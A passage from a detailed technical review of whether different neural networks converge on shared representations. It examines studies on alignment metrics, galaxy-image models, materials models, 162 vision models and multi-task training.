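With equal signal and noise, this is 0.91 for a direction with $\lambda=10$ and 0.09 for one with $\lambda=0.1$. The networks share the rule equally in both directions, but they would appear to agree on only one. Since $\lambda$ grows with the number of examples, a hundred times as much data would bring the weak direction up to 0.91.

Umar and Laio found that, as the training set grows, alignment rises, dips to a minimum near the size at which the network can only just fit every example, and then rises again. In their linear networks, the minimum comes when the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions. The same dip appeared in nonlinear networks, including ones trained on real data. Bangachev and colleagues also attribute part of the mismatch between models to noise, and report an experiment in which alignment was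 greater when both models had trained on more data.

Training noise doesn't explain the ImageNet result very well, since same-modality pairs agreed in the weaker modes. It may better explain the private components that Chen and Bonner found in networks differing only in their random starts. But those networks shared their training data, including any label noise, so their differences would have to come from the starting weights or the course of training.

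The number of test inputs can hide agreement even when both models learned a direction well. With $d$ components on each side and a shared direction whose squared correlation is $r$, Sun and colleagues use a result from random-matrix theory to predict how many pairs of inputs are needed before the direction stands out from chance correlations:

$$n^{*}=d\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

For their main pair of models, with $d=64$, the formula gave between 145 and 1,032 pairs for the nine shared directions they detected. By the same formula, shared directions are hard to find in a wide representation with a small test set. With 1,024 inputs and 100 components on each side, a shared direction needs a true correlation of about 0.33 to stand out. With 500 components, it needs 0.98. The formula applies to a method that searches for correlated directions, so it doesn't directly limit RSA or ridge regression,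 but it gives good reason to distrust a report of private directions based on a thousand inputs or fewer.

Neuroscience provides similar evidence. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) found that people share dimensions of visual activity across nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, once the responses of different brains are aligned. They argue that methods focused on the strongest dimensions had missed most of the information about the images. People share far more biology than a language model shares with a vision model, so the finding may not carry over to AI models, but it shows that low-variance dimensions can be shared.

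Two models may also contain the same features at different strengths. Bangachev and colleagues list these differences in magnitude as one reason overall geometry can diverge. For example, whether a picture shows a famous place might account for much of the variance in a language model, while viewpoint accounts for most of it in a vision model, even though both models encode both properties. RSA would score this as disagreement. A few extremely large activations can also make a direction dominant without making it important. Real differences in organisation are probably the best explanation for the ImageNet gap, given how closely models of one modality agree, but those differences could include both missing features and features with different strengths.

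### Model size and the width of the shared subspace

None of these experiments shows that the shared subspace widens as models grow. *Back into Plato's Cave* comes closest to testing this. It compared twelve language models with DINOv2, using both individual pictures and class averages, and RSA peaked at three modes in 23 of the 24 cases. The peak therefore doesn't seem to depend on the language model. But it marks where agreement is most concentrated, so it could stay at three modes even if larger models shared more of their weaker directions.

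Herbst and colleagues compared several language models, but their figure of roughly 100 dimensions is the number needed for the neighbour score, and they did not count shared directions at each size. Chen and Bonner varied starting points, architectures and tasks. Sun and colleagues did include text models of many sizes, and found that moving from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters in the Qwen3.5 family raised scores on ordinary captions. However, a text-embedding model with 110 million parameters matched or beat the largest of these on every dataset, so the kind of training mattered at least as much as size. The scores also measure how well one representation predicts another or supports a medical classifier, which can improve without any new direction becoming shared.

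A proper test would count the shared directions in pairs of small models and in pairs of large ones, using the same threshold for both. It would also need more inputs for the larger models, because a shared direction needs a higher correlation to be detected when there are more components to search.

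## Galaxy images and the effect of fitting a linear map

Fitting a linear map from one model's representation to another's before comparing them can reveal features that the two models share at different strengths. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, did this with galaxy images and models of different sizes, and found that agreement grew faster with model size after fitting the map than before.

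The study distinguishes two kinds of similarity. Native geometry is the pattern of nearest neighbours in the raw representations, measured by cosine similarity. Linear recoverability is the agreement between two representations after a regression is trained to predict one from the other, using pairs of images known to show the same galaxy.

### Shared features at different strengths

Take four galaxies, one for each combination of spiral or smooth and red or blue. Let $s$ be 1 for a spiral and 0 for a smooth galaxy, and let $c$ be 1 for red and 0 for blue. Two models represent each galaxy as

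$$A=(10s,\ c),\qquad B=(s,\ 10c)$$

A galaxy's nearest neighbour by ordinary distance has the same shape but the other colour in model A, and the same colour but the other shape in model B. These neighbours never match, so mutual k-NN with one neighbour is 0, even though both models contain only the same two features. Multiplying A's first coordinate by 0.1 and its second by 10 turns A into B, and the score becomes 1.

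A fitted map can also raise agreement by shrinking strong directions that the other model lacks. Either way, the raw geometry hides shared information.

### Sixteen models and two sky surveys

The Legacy Survey and Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) photographed many of the same galaxies with different filters, depth and sharpness. Hoy and colleagues gave 16 models the images of 16,384 galaxies from both surveys. The models have between 15 million and 1.1 billion parameters and come from five families. AstroPT learned from galaxy images, while ConvNeXt, DINOv2, ViT and I-JEPA learned mostly from ordinary pictures.

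The main comparison is between one model's representations of the two surveys, so it measures how consistently a model represents two views of a galaxy. This is only indirect evidence about whether different models converge.

Hoy and colleagues used ridge regression on 13,107 galaxies to fit a linear map that predicts a model's HSC representation from its Legacy representation. They computed mutual k-NN with ten neighbours among the other 3,277 galaxies. The average score was 0.022 before the map and 0.042 after it, compared with 0.003 by chance. Even after the map, a galaxy's two lists of ten neighbours had an average of only 0.42 galaxies in common.

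To measure the effect of size, they fitted a line for each model family relating the score to the logarithm of the parameter count. They did this for scores before and after the linear mapping, then subtracted the first slope from the second. The table shows this difference per tenfold increase in parameters, averaged over families.

| Map | All five families | Without I-JEPA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legacy to HSC | 0.0072 | 0.0054 |
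| Legacy to HSC, 256 dimensions on each side | 0.0086 | 0.0067 |
| HSC to Legacy | 0.0045 | 0.0010 |

In the main direction, the difference was positive in all five families, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries. The difference was small, about 0.07 more shared neighbours out of ten for each tenfold increase in size, but that is roughly a third of the average gain from mapping. The result also held for other neighbourhood sizes and regression penalties.

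I-JEPA strongly influences these averages. It has only two models, with 630 million and 1 billion parameters, but counts as much as any other family. The gain from mapping differed by only about 0.003 between the two models, yet I-JEPA accounts for 40% of the total in the first row. Without I-JEPA, the effect in the reverse direction nearly disappears.

A difference in slopes is also a slightly awkward measure here, because the map roughly doubles the scores. Doubling every score would double any existing upward trend, so the difference would be positive even if larger models didn't benefit proportionally more.

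### Whether the map creates the agreement

A flexible enough regression can fit any data, even with predictors unrelated to the target. With 1,024 random predictors, it would explain about 8% of the variance in the 13,107 galaxies used to fit it. Because such a fit would not predict new galaxies, Hoy and colleagues computed scores only on galaxies that the regression had never used and searched for neighbours only among those. They also shuffled the pairing of the two surveys and refitted the maps 200 times. No shuffle gave as large a difference in slopes as the real data.

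Larger models tend to have wider representations, which give the regression more coordinates. Reducing both sides to their 256 strongest principal components removed this advantage, and the difference in slopes remained. The average score after mapping rose to about 0.050, perhaps because the regression overfitted less.

Testing on held-out galaxies resolves the worry about overfitting, but the trend might still arise because larger networks preserve more of the original image, from which a regression can extract the information it needs. Even Chen and Bonner's untrained networks shared some dimensions. Repeating the galaxy test with untrained networks of each size would show how much of the trend depends on learning.

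### Rotation, stretching and sparse features

Rotating a representation or changing its overall scale leaves every cosine similarity the same, so the map could not have raised the score if the two representations differed only in those ways. Hoy and colleagues confirmed that the fitted maps were far from rotations. The maps scored 0.88 to 0.91 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match to a scaled rotation. They stretched some directions far more than others, with a typical spread of 6 to 23 times around the average, depending on the model. The linear part alone kept about 99% of the gain, so shifting all the points by a constant contributed almost nothing.

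The example with shape and colour would produce uneven stretching, but uneven stretching doesn't prove that the models store shared features at different strengths. Regression also shrinks directions that don't help prediction, so two representations with some identical features and some unrelated ones would need an uneven map too.

Hoy and colleagues then tested whether sparse features agree more. They applied the same regression to features from sparse autoencoders with 2,048 entries and to features from a block-sparse featuriser, a variant that groups directions. The scores were 0.033 and 0.035, above the 0.022 for the raw representations but below the 0.042 from mapping the full representations directly. Neither method consistently strengthened the trend with size, and changing the number of active features from 10 to 20 or 40 did not help.

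By contrast, Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse features often agreed better between image and text models than the full representations did. The two results are compatible if sparse coding has some of the same effect as fitting a map, for example by giving weak features more weight. Sparse coding would then improve on the raw geometry, but not on a comparison that already includes a fitted map. It also discards some information, which could explain why it did worse here.

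### Maps between different models

A secondary experiment by Hoy and colleagues is closer to the question of convergence. They compared 101 pairs of models from different families on the same Legacy images, with every representation reduced to 256 dimensions. The average score was 0.050 before mapping. Mapping raised the average by 0.060, and it raised the score in both directions for every pair.

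The gain was larger when both models were large, growing by 0.026 for each tenfold increase in the size of the smaller model. This trend is much stronger than the one in the two-survey comparison, but the 101 pairs reuse the same 16 models, so they aren't independent evidence.

The average gain from fitting a map was 0.059 from the larger model to the smaller and 0.062 from the smaller to the larger. If large models contained the features of small ones plus many others, the larger-to-smaller map should have worked better. Cutting every model to 256 dimensions may have hidden such a difference, because it removes much of a large model's extra capacity.

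### Shared information outside the dominant directions

The galaxy results count against the strict view that models agree only along their dominant directions, because fitting a linear map recovers shared information that the raw geometry underweights. However, Hoy and colleagues mapped only one representation in each comparison and left the other unchanged. Recovered information therefore had to be strong enough in the unchanged representation to affect its nearest neighbours. The test can find features that are weak in one representation, but it would mostly miss those that are weak in both.

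Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, compared a model's representations of HSC galaxy images with the same model's representations of James Webb Space Telescope images. Removing the five strongest principal components from both sets raised neighbour overlap by 28% but reduced CKA to 37% of its original value. These components accounted for most of the CKA score but made the neighbours agree less. Some of the rise in overlap may come from removing an offset common to all the inputs, since Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting the average representation and rescaling also raises alignment.

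The recovered agreement still occupied few dimensions. Hoy and colleagues reproduced 90% of the gain with a median of 4.8% of the map's directions, or about 37 in a representation of width 768. This falls between the three modes at which agreement peaked on ImageNet and the roughly 100 dimensions Herbst and colleagues needed for Wikipedia pictures. Neither 37 nor 100 is an upper limit on the number of shared directions.

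Nor does the trend with size show that larger models share more features, since the same few may simply become less noisy.

### Earlier tests on galaxies

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, had already tested whether raw agreement rises with model size. Using images from the same two surveys, along with Webb images and spectra, they compared a smaller case with a larger one from the same model family 96 times. Calibrated neighbour overlap was higher in the larger case in 60 comparisons (62%), while calibrated CKA showed no significant trend. The statistical test treated the comparisons as independent, although many reuse the same model.

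The model families differed a lot. For ViT, overlap between Legacy and HSC images rose from 1.2% at 86 million parameters to 3.5% at 632 million, while for ConvNeXt it stayed close to 1.1% across a thirteenfold range of sizes.

In DINOv3, by contrast, only 9 of the 27 comparisons went in the predicted direction. Its smaller models were trained to imitate the largest one. On Webb images, as these student models grew from 21 million to 840 million parameters, their overlap with the teacher rose from 27.8% to 40.5%, but their average overlap with other families fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. Extra capacity brought the students closer to the teacher, whose representation was not the one the other families shared.

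Duraphe and colleagues examined 36 models and searched every layer for the best agreement. After accounting for representation width, survey and model family, they found no reliable increase with parameter count. This is consistent with the weak native trend that Hoy and colleagues reported. But adjusting for width may remove part of a real effect, because models grow partly by getting wider and the chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

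They also tested whether a linear predictor of redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, would work on the other survey after being fitted on one. Within one survey, predictors explained about half of the variance in redshift on average. Across surveys, every predictor did worse than guessing the average redshift, with a median $R^2$ of −1.43, even though all the model pairs had significant neighbour overlap. Similarly, in the shape-and-colour example, a rule for reading colour from model A would give values ten times too large in model B.

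A learned map can correct this kind of mismatch. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, compared two interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. The two models differed in which atoms they placed close together, but a linear predictor of material properties fitted to one model kept most of its accuracy on the other after a learned linear transformation.

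### Models of molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test outside astronomy. It compares 59 models, mostly of molecules, materials and proteins, with a few general language models, using a measure that Huh and colleagues designed as an intermediate between CKA and mutual k-NN. Among the materials models, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to those of the best performer, UMA Medium, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The trend also appeared within model families as models grew.

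Training data could explain much of this. The test structures came from OMat24, a dataset that UMA and many of the other models had trained on. Models trained on OMat24 should both predict its energies well and resemble UMA. Edamadaka and colleagues found that two models with different architectures, both trained on OMat24, were more alike than two models with the same architecture trained on different data.

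Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly on molecules unlike their training data, yet their representations contained almost the same information because they lacked the same things. Similar representations therefore do not always mean that the models perform well.

Other work on atoms has measured how much a linear map leaves unexplained. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, fitted linear maps between the features of four potentials on about 257,000 atoms with their surroundings and tested them on 1,000 others. The average error was 0.66, where 0 is perfect reconstruction and 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average. This means the maps explained about 56% of the variance. For versions of one architecture trained on different datasets, the average error was 0.31, or about 90% explained.

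When Chorna and colleagues fitted a separate linear map around each test atom, the average error between the four potentials fell to 0.37, which means the maps explained about 86% of the variance. Hoy and colleagues suggest that local maps might also reveal more agreement between galaxy representations. They did not fit local maps, but their own check gives little support for this, because the errors left by the single map were almost unrelated between neighbouring galaxies.

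PET-MAD, the potential that best reconstructed the others, had the smallest training set of the four, with 96,000 structures, while the largest had 569 million. Its training structures were unusually diverse, so variety may have mattered more than quantity.

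## Counting shared dimensions in 162 vision models

The galaxy comparisons scored whole representations, so they couldn't show how many separate features two models shared. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, by Florian Mahner, Johannes Roth and colleagues, came closer to counting them. It split the representations of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and measured how widely each dimension recurs in the other models. The dimensions of larger models recurred no more widely than those of smaller ones. But the method gives every model the same number of dimensions, which limits what the result implies about scale.

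### From activations to fifty dimensions

Mahner, Roth and colleagues took 12 photographs from each of the 1,854 object categories in the THINGS image collection, 22,248 in all. They recorded each model's activations in the layer just before the output layer. Of the 162 models, 99 are convolutional networks, 51 are transformers and 12 have other designs.

Because the coordinates of different models don't correspond, the next step was to turn each model's activations into a matrix of similarities between images. For images $i$ and $j$ with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$,

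$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The best setting for $\sigma$ was usually 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between two images. At 0.4, two images at the median distance have a similarity of 0.04, while two images half as far apart have one of 0.46. The matrix therefore mainly records which images are unusually close together.

They then approximated the matrix as

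$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\ge 0$$

where $W$ has a row for each image and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension, and its entries, called loadings, give the strength with which each image belongs to it. To get the similarity of two images, multiply their loadings on each dimension and add up the 50 products. Two photographs of dogs might be similar because both have high loadings on an "animal" dimension and on a "brown" one.

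Since no loading can be negative, a dimension can add to similarity but never reduce it. This constraint also largely fixes the axes. Without it, any rotation of the columns of $W$ would give the same similarities, so asking whether a particular dimension recurs in another model would make little sense.

### Matching dimensions one to one

All the models processed the same images, so a dimension in one model can be compared directly with a dimension in another by comparing their loadings. For loading vectors $w$ and $w'$, the agreement is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

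$$s(w,w')=\frac{(w^{\top}w')^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert w'\rVert^2}$$

This ignores the overall size of the loadings. A dimension that is strong in one model and weak in another can still match perfectly, whereas the difference in strength would lower RSA and CKA scores.

For every pair of models, an algorithm found the one-to-one pairing of dimensions with the highest total agreement. If each dimension had instead taken its best match, 43% of the candidates would never have been chosen and others would have been chosen more than once, but scores would have risen by only about 0.012 on average.

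The universality of a dimension is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, after null calibration. To calibrate, Mahner, Roth and colleagues shuffled the partner model's images 1,000 times and repeated the matching each time.

Universality is not a convergent fraction, because no threshold separates matches from non-matches. A score of 0.5 could mean a perfect match in half of the models and no match in the rest, or a mediocre match in all of them.

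### How widely the dimensions recur

The 8,100 dimensions scored from 0.0003 to 0.54, with an average of about 0.20. Random noise put through the same procedure scored 0.03. So the typical dimension recurs well above chance, but none is close to literally universal. Of the models, 80% had dimensions in both the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

To set a ceiling for comparison, Mahner, Roth and colleagues repeated the factorisation of each model from different random starts. The median agreement between two factorisations of the same model was 0.84, and the most universal dimension scored 0.54, or 64% of that. They point out that this ceiling is generous because only the factorisation varied. Two training runs of one network would probably agree less, so 0.54 may be closer to the practical maximum than the 64% suggests.

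Untrained networks complicate the picture. Networks with random weights, covering all 79 architectures in the study, scored only 0.047 against the trained models. Against each other they scored 0.223, slightly higher than the trained models' average. Similar processing of the same images is apparently enough to produce that much agreement without any learning. Training replaces the dimensions that untrained networks share with different ones, but the average score gives no sign that trained networks share more. (The comparison is loose, since each group was scored against its own members.)

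Agreement was also higher earlier in the networks. Average universality fell from 0.377 near the input to 0.349 halfway through, 0.243 near the end and 0.196 in the penultimate layer. The main results come from the penultimate layer, where the models agreed least, although these averages also have different reference groups.

### What the shared dimensions represent

To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner, Roth and colleagues picked a representative sample of 1,059. For each one, they showed online participants the 64 images with the highest loadings, using at most one image per category. Participants judged whether the images shared a concept, a visual property such as colour, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they judged that the images shared a concept, with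 or without a visual property.

Individual raters agreed with the majority only 65% of the time, but a check without raters gave the same result. Word embeddings of the category names predicted loadings much better for universal dimensions than for model-specific ones, with a correlation of 0.62 between universality and prediction accuracy. When the predictors were simple image statistics such as brightness and edges, the correlation was zero. An image's category accounted for about 78% of the variation in loadings in the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with 29% in the least universal tenth.

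Some of this depends on the layer, since one would expect to find object categories in a classifier's penultimate layer. Near the input, raters found a purely conceptual theme in only 3% of dimensions. But the more widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth.

The uninterpretable dimensions may partly come from the factorisation. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method and warns that surplus dimensions can split coherent groups or fit noise. If a model's similarity matrix supported only 30 dimensions, the other 20 would have to split groups or fit noise, and they would probably match none in other models. The high ceiling of 0.84 doesn't rule this out, because repeated factorisations of one matrix can fit the same noise.

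The study can't show whether models share finer distinctions within a category, the kind on which language and vision models differed in the largest galleries. When Mahner, Roth and colleagues restricted the comparison to images of a single category, universality was almost indistinguishable from chance. They attribute this to having only 12 images per category, which seems right.

### Monkey visual cortex and human judgments

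Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting brain activity and human judgments. The brain data came from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that viewed the same 22,248 images. This region is a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. Across the 162 models, a model's average universality correlated at 0.74 with how well its dimensions predicted this activity.

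The human data were about 4.6 million judgments in which a person saw three objects and picked the odd one out. For these data, the correlation with universality was 0.76. Dividing each model's dimensions into two halves by universality gave more direct evidence. The 25 most universal dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other 25 predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more universal half also predicted the monkey recordings significantly better.

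Mahner, Roth and colleagues suggest that both models and brains reflect the structure of the visual world. The monkey result fits this explanation better than the human result does. Among untrained networks, universality had almost no correlation with how well they predicted monkey brain activity (0.06), but a correlation of 0.67 with how well they predicted human choices, even though these networks barely beat guessing. Part of the link with human judgments therefore seems not to depend on learning.

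People also influence the models more directly, by choosing which photographs to take and which categories to label, and many of the 162 models learned from those labels. The paper notes that its models are mostly built for tasks that people find useful. It also compared nine models before and after extra training designed to bring them closer to human similarity judgments. Average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258, with increases in eight of the nine. Moving a model toward human judgments therefore tends to move it toward other vision models too, as one would expect whether the common cause is the visual world or human choices about data.

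### Strong dimensions are not more universal

How much a dimension contributes to its model's similarity structure is almost unrelated to its universality, which suggests that models do not agree only along their dominant directions. Mahner, Roth and colleagues measured this contribution by removing one dimension at a time and calculating how much less of the variance in the similarity matrix the remaining 49 explained. The rank correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions, and the median correlation within a model was 0.08.

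Within the 50 dimensions, model-specific ones contribute about as much as shared ones, and some fairly weak dimensions appear in many models. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the dominant-directions view.

The loss is an imperfect measure of a dimension's strength, though. If the reconstruction is perfect, removing a dimension that adds 0.05 to every similarity increases the loss exactly as much as removing one that makes a twentieth of the images fully similar to each other. But the first dimension doesn't help to tell any images apart. Some model-specific dimensions may be important only because they reduce the loss, not because they help to distinguish images.

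The result also seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner, who found that widely shared components mostly had high variance. But they included very weak components, whereas a factorisation into 50 dimensions discards most of the weak structure, so both results could be true. Suppose a model has 1,000 dimensions, that half of the 50 strongest are shared regardless of their exact strength, and that none of the other 950 are. Someone who examined all 1,000 would find that only strong dimensions are shared, while someone who kept only the top 50 would find no relation between strength and sharing.

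Even before the factorisation, properties that vary little across the images hardly affect the distances between them. The near-zero correlation therefore applies to the stronger part of each representation and gives no information about the weaker tail, where the medical scans and the visual cortex data suggested there may be more to find.

A different method gives a different impression of the shared features. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on the activations of several vision models at once. They report that the shared concepts it finds are important, ranging from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. Their training objective rewards directions that help rebuild every model's activations, so the dictionary more easily picks up features that are strong in several models. This means it isn't a neutral test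 of whether shared features tend to be strong.

### Universality and model size

Mahner, Roth and colleagues averaged the universality of each model's 50 dimensions. This average had a correlation of 0.08 with the number of parameters, which is not statistically significant. With 162 models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.07 to 0.23, so size accounts for at most about 5% of the variation between these models. The interval would be wider if it took into account that some models are related, such as the many ResNets.

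ImageNet accuracy predicted universality no better. Among the 101 models with a reported accuracy, the rank correlation with universality was −0.04. The ordinary correlation was 0.19, just short of significance, but the difference between the two correlations suggests that a few unusual models produced the higher figure.

The lack of a trend with size is probably not specific to counting dimensions. Ranking the models by universality gave nearly the same order as ranking them by CKA, with a correlation of 0.89. CKA could therefore have a moderate correlation with size, up to about 0.5, but not a strong one.

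However, a correlation across a mixed collection is a weak test of what happens when a model grows. Architecture, objective and training data all varied along with size, which can hide a real effect of size. For example, 25 of the models are ResNet-50s, each trained on a different, mostly narrow visual task, and they had low universality for reasons unrelated to size.

The collection contains some series that would make a better test, such as ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The published analysis doesn't compare sizes within a series, but anyone could, because the 50-dimensional factorisations of all 162 models are public.

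### Why the 2024 trend does not appear

Huh and colleagues had found that more competent models agreed more, both among 78 vision models and between language and vision models. The study of 162 models could differ from their language–vision experiment because it compared only vision models. A language model has to infer what things look like from text, and it may keep improving at this as it grows, while even a small vision model receives the images directly. But this can't explain the contrast with their experiment on 78 vision models.

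A likelier reason is how the two studies averaged their scores. Huh and colleagues grouped the vision models by competence and measured agreement within each group. The newer study averaged each model's agreement with all the others, strong and weak. Suppose 16 of the 162 models are large, any two large models agree at 0.4, and every other pair agrees at 0.2. Agreement within groups then doubles from 0.2 among small models to 0.4 among large ones. But average agreement with all 161 other models rises only from 0.2 for a small model to 0.219 for a large one, because 146 of the large model's partners are small. Ordinary variation between models would easily hide a difference that small.

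An average over all the models is therefore a poor test of the capacity argument, which concerns pairs of large models. It is a better test of whether larger models move toward the features most models already share, and in this collection they don't seem to.

The two studies also measured competence differently. The 162-model study used ImageNet accuracy, a narrower measure than the 19 tasks of the 2024 study. It also left out the 61 models with no reported accuracy, which may have removed much of the variation in competence. The low universality of the narrowly trained ResNets fits the 2024 finding reasonably well.

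The newer study uses a collection of models that is in some respects older. It ranges from AlexNet (2012) to several versions of CLIP, and most of its models are convolutional. It includes no DINOv2 or DINOv3 models, which provided most of the evidence in the language–vision comparisons. If convergence appears only among very large models trained on very varied data, few models in this collection could show it.

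The result could also depend on the choice of layer. The penultimate layer is close to the training objective, so two large models with different objectives may differ there even if their middle layers are alike. In the calibrated comparisons of language and vision models, changing the layer alone removed or reversed a trend with size. Mahner, Roth and colleagues repeated their analyses of interpretability and of brain and behavioural data at other depths, but they report the correlation with size only for the penultimate layer.

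The fixed number of dimensions is the most serious limitation for testing whether shared features increase. Every model has 50 dimensions, each matched to one dimension in the other model, so only the quality of the matches can vary. If a large model has several hundred well-supported dimensions, the factorisation has to merge or drop most of them. Shared features beyond the first 50 then add nothing to its score, and merged dimensions may match those of a small model badly. The count claim could therefore be true without showing up in these results, and the results test the fraction claim only for the strongest part of each representation.

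When Mahner, Roth and colleagues ranked the models by universality using 10, 30 or 100 dimensions, the rankings hardly differed from the original, with correlations of at least 0.93. The correlation was lower at 200 dimensions, the setting that keeps the most weak structure. Either the additional dimensions contain real differences between models or they mostly fit noise.

The related method could help decide between these, because it chooses the number of dimensions by testing how well each candidate number predicts similarities left out of the fit. Mahner, Lam and colleagues found that the best number ranged from 2 to 268 across datasets of human judgments, brain recordings, word associations and the activations of one CLIP model. If the best number also varies widely between vision models, 50 is too many for some and too few for others. Choosing the number separately for each model would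 show whether larger models have more dimensions, and matching the dimensions of large models with each other would then show how many of the extra dimensions they share.

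## Whether training on more tasks makes models more alike

The study of 162 vision models found no link between a model's size and how widely its dimensions recur. But the argument that more tasks leave fewer possible solutions is about training rather than size, and it is hard to test because the largest models usually have the most varied training too. Broader training can mean learning more tasks from the same inputs, such as estimating depth as well as naming objects, or learning one task from more varied inputs. Huh and colleagues count both as constraints on the solution, but their experiment with 78 vision models didn't isolate the effect of either.

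A controlled experiment with small networks supports the idea that the first kind of breadth makes models more alike. The evidence for the second kind is weaker and comes mostly from models with very narrow training.

### Seven geometry tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer questions about 5,075 real cities, each identified by a random number. The networks never received the cities' coordinates, only short lines of text that each stated a question and its answer. There were seven tasks: finding the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one city to another, the angle formed by three cities, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside a polygon, and whether two line segments cross.

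Park trained three networks from different random starts for each set of tasks and compared their representations of the cities with CKA. All the networks had the same six-layer design, and every run processed 42 million lines, so only the tasks differed between sets.

Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. The angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet, the compass-direction task separate clusters, and the distance task thread-like shapes. Even networks that learned the same task from different starting points varied considerably. Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike. In the last three layers, average similarity, measured by CKA, levelled off at around 0.85 for two and three tasks, while in the third layer it was still rising.

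These averages include only pairs of networks with no task in common, so a shared task can't explain the agreement. With seven tasks, two such networks can have at most three each. The averages also exclude the crossing task, which no network learned when trained on it alone, although networks learned it alongside any other task.

A second task might help because it can determine parts of the map that the first does not. Stretching the whole map from east to west doesn't change which cities lie inside a polygon, so the inside task doesn't determine the map's proportions, but adding distances does. Once a set of tasks has determined the whole map, further questions about it add little, which could explain the levelling-off. This can't be the full explanation, because distances alone determine everything about the map except its orientation and whether it is mirrored, yet the distance task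 produced the representations least like the others.

By Shi and colleagues' formula, the chance CKA score here is below 0.06, because every representation had 256 dimensions and Park compared about 4,500 cities. The width artefact that inflated earlier CKA scores is therefore not a concern.

The amount of distinct data did vary with the number of tasks, because each task had a million lines. A single-task network saw each line 42 times, and a three-task network 14 times. This probably makes little difference, because each city already appears about 400 times in a million distance questions, far more than a network needs to learn the city's position. Training single-task networks on three million distinct lines would show whether it does.

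The experiment is good evidence that adding tasks makes networks of a fixed size more similar. It is less certain how far this generalises, because Park tested one small architecture and all seven tasks depend on the same two coordinates. Some of the tasks are also closely related, such as computing a distance and computing a perimeter, which is a sum of distances. Real tasks such as translation and arithmetic may have much less in common.

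### Instruction tuning and brain scans

Large language models offer only indirect evidence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared models with recordings of brain activity. If broad training pushes models toward a representation that brains share, instruction tuning should bring them closer to the brain data, because it trains them further on many tasks phrased as instructions.

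Aw and colleagues found an average improvement of 6% in the match to brain data across 25 models, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Even a consistent improvement would not show that models become more alike, because two models can both match brain data better without becoming more similar to each other.

### Networks trained on one visual task

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* scores 162 models on universality, which is how well a model's dimensions match those of the other models. Twenty-five of them have the same architecture and were trained on the same images, the indoor scenes of the Taskonomy collection, but each learned a different task. The average universality of these 25 networks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the type of task, and the median for all 162 models was 0.22.

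Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, followed by those trained on three-dimensional, geometric and two-dimensional tasks. The network trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation among 23 of these networks.

The choice of task clearly matters, but this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the number of tasks, because many of the higher-scoring models also learned only one. The study lists 162 models, of which 77 are ImageNet classifiers, with 64 trained on the standard set of 1,000 classes and 13 on the larger ImageNet-21K.

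The low scores may reflect the choice of models. Universality depends on which models are compared, and nearly half of those on the same list learned to classify objects. A network that learned to estimate depth might score low because it is unlike object classifiers, even if it closely resembles other depth-estimation networks.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose the Taskonomy networks agree with each other at 0.20, about the average for the whole collection, but agree with the other 137 models at only 0.05. Each would then score

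$$\frac{24\times0.20+137\times0.05}{161}\approx0.07$$

This is within the range scored in the study. The study's untrained networks followed the same pattern, agreeing far more with each other than with the trained models.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the choice of models. Keeping a random fifth of the collection gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.97, and leaving out models of the same architecture class gave 0.83. Neither test resolves the objection, because a random fifth has roughly the same proportion of object classifiers as the full collection, and many of the models in the other architecture classes are ImageNet classifiers too. Scoring the 25 networks only against one another would resolve it.

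### One task with more varied images

Training on more object classes made no detectable difference to universality. Mahner, Roth and colleagues compared six models trained on ImageNet-1K with six from the same architecture families trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21 times as many classes. The groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, but with six models in each, the true difference could be nearly a full standard deviation in either direction.

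As with model size, averaging over the whole collection would hide most of the expected effect. If agreement among the 13 models trained on ImageNet-21K were 0.10 higher, their average agreement with the whole collection would rise by less than 0.01.

Seven CLIP models with the same architecture gave a similar result. They were trained on different web collections of images and captions, some with 400 million pairs and others with billions. Their universality scores varied less than those within random groups of seven models. This suggests that the choice of web collection has little effect on universality, although the models' shared architecture and objective would also make their scores similar.

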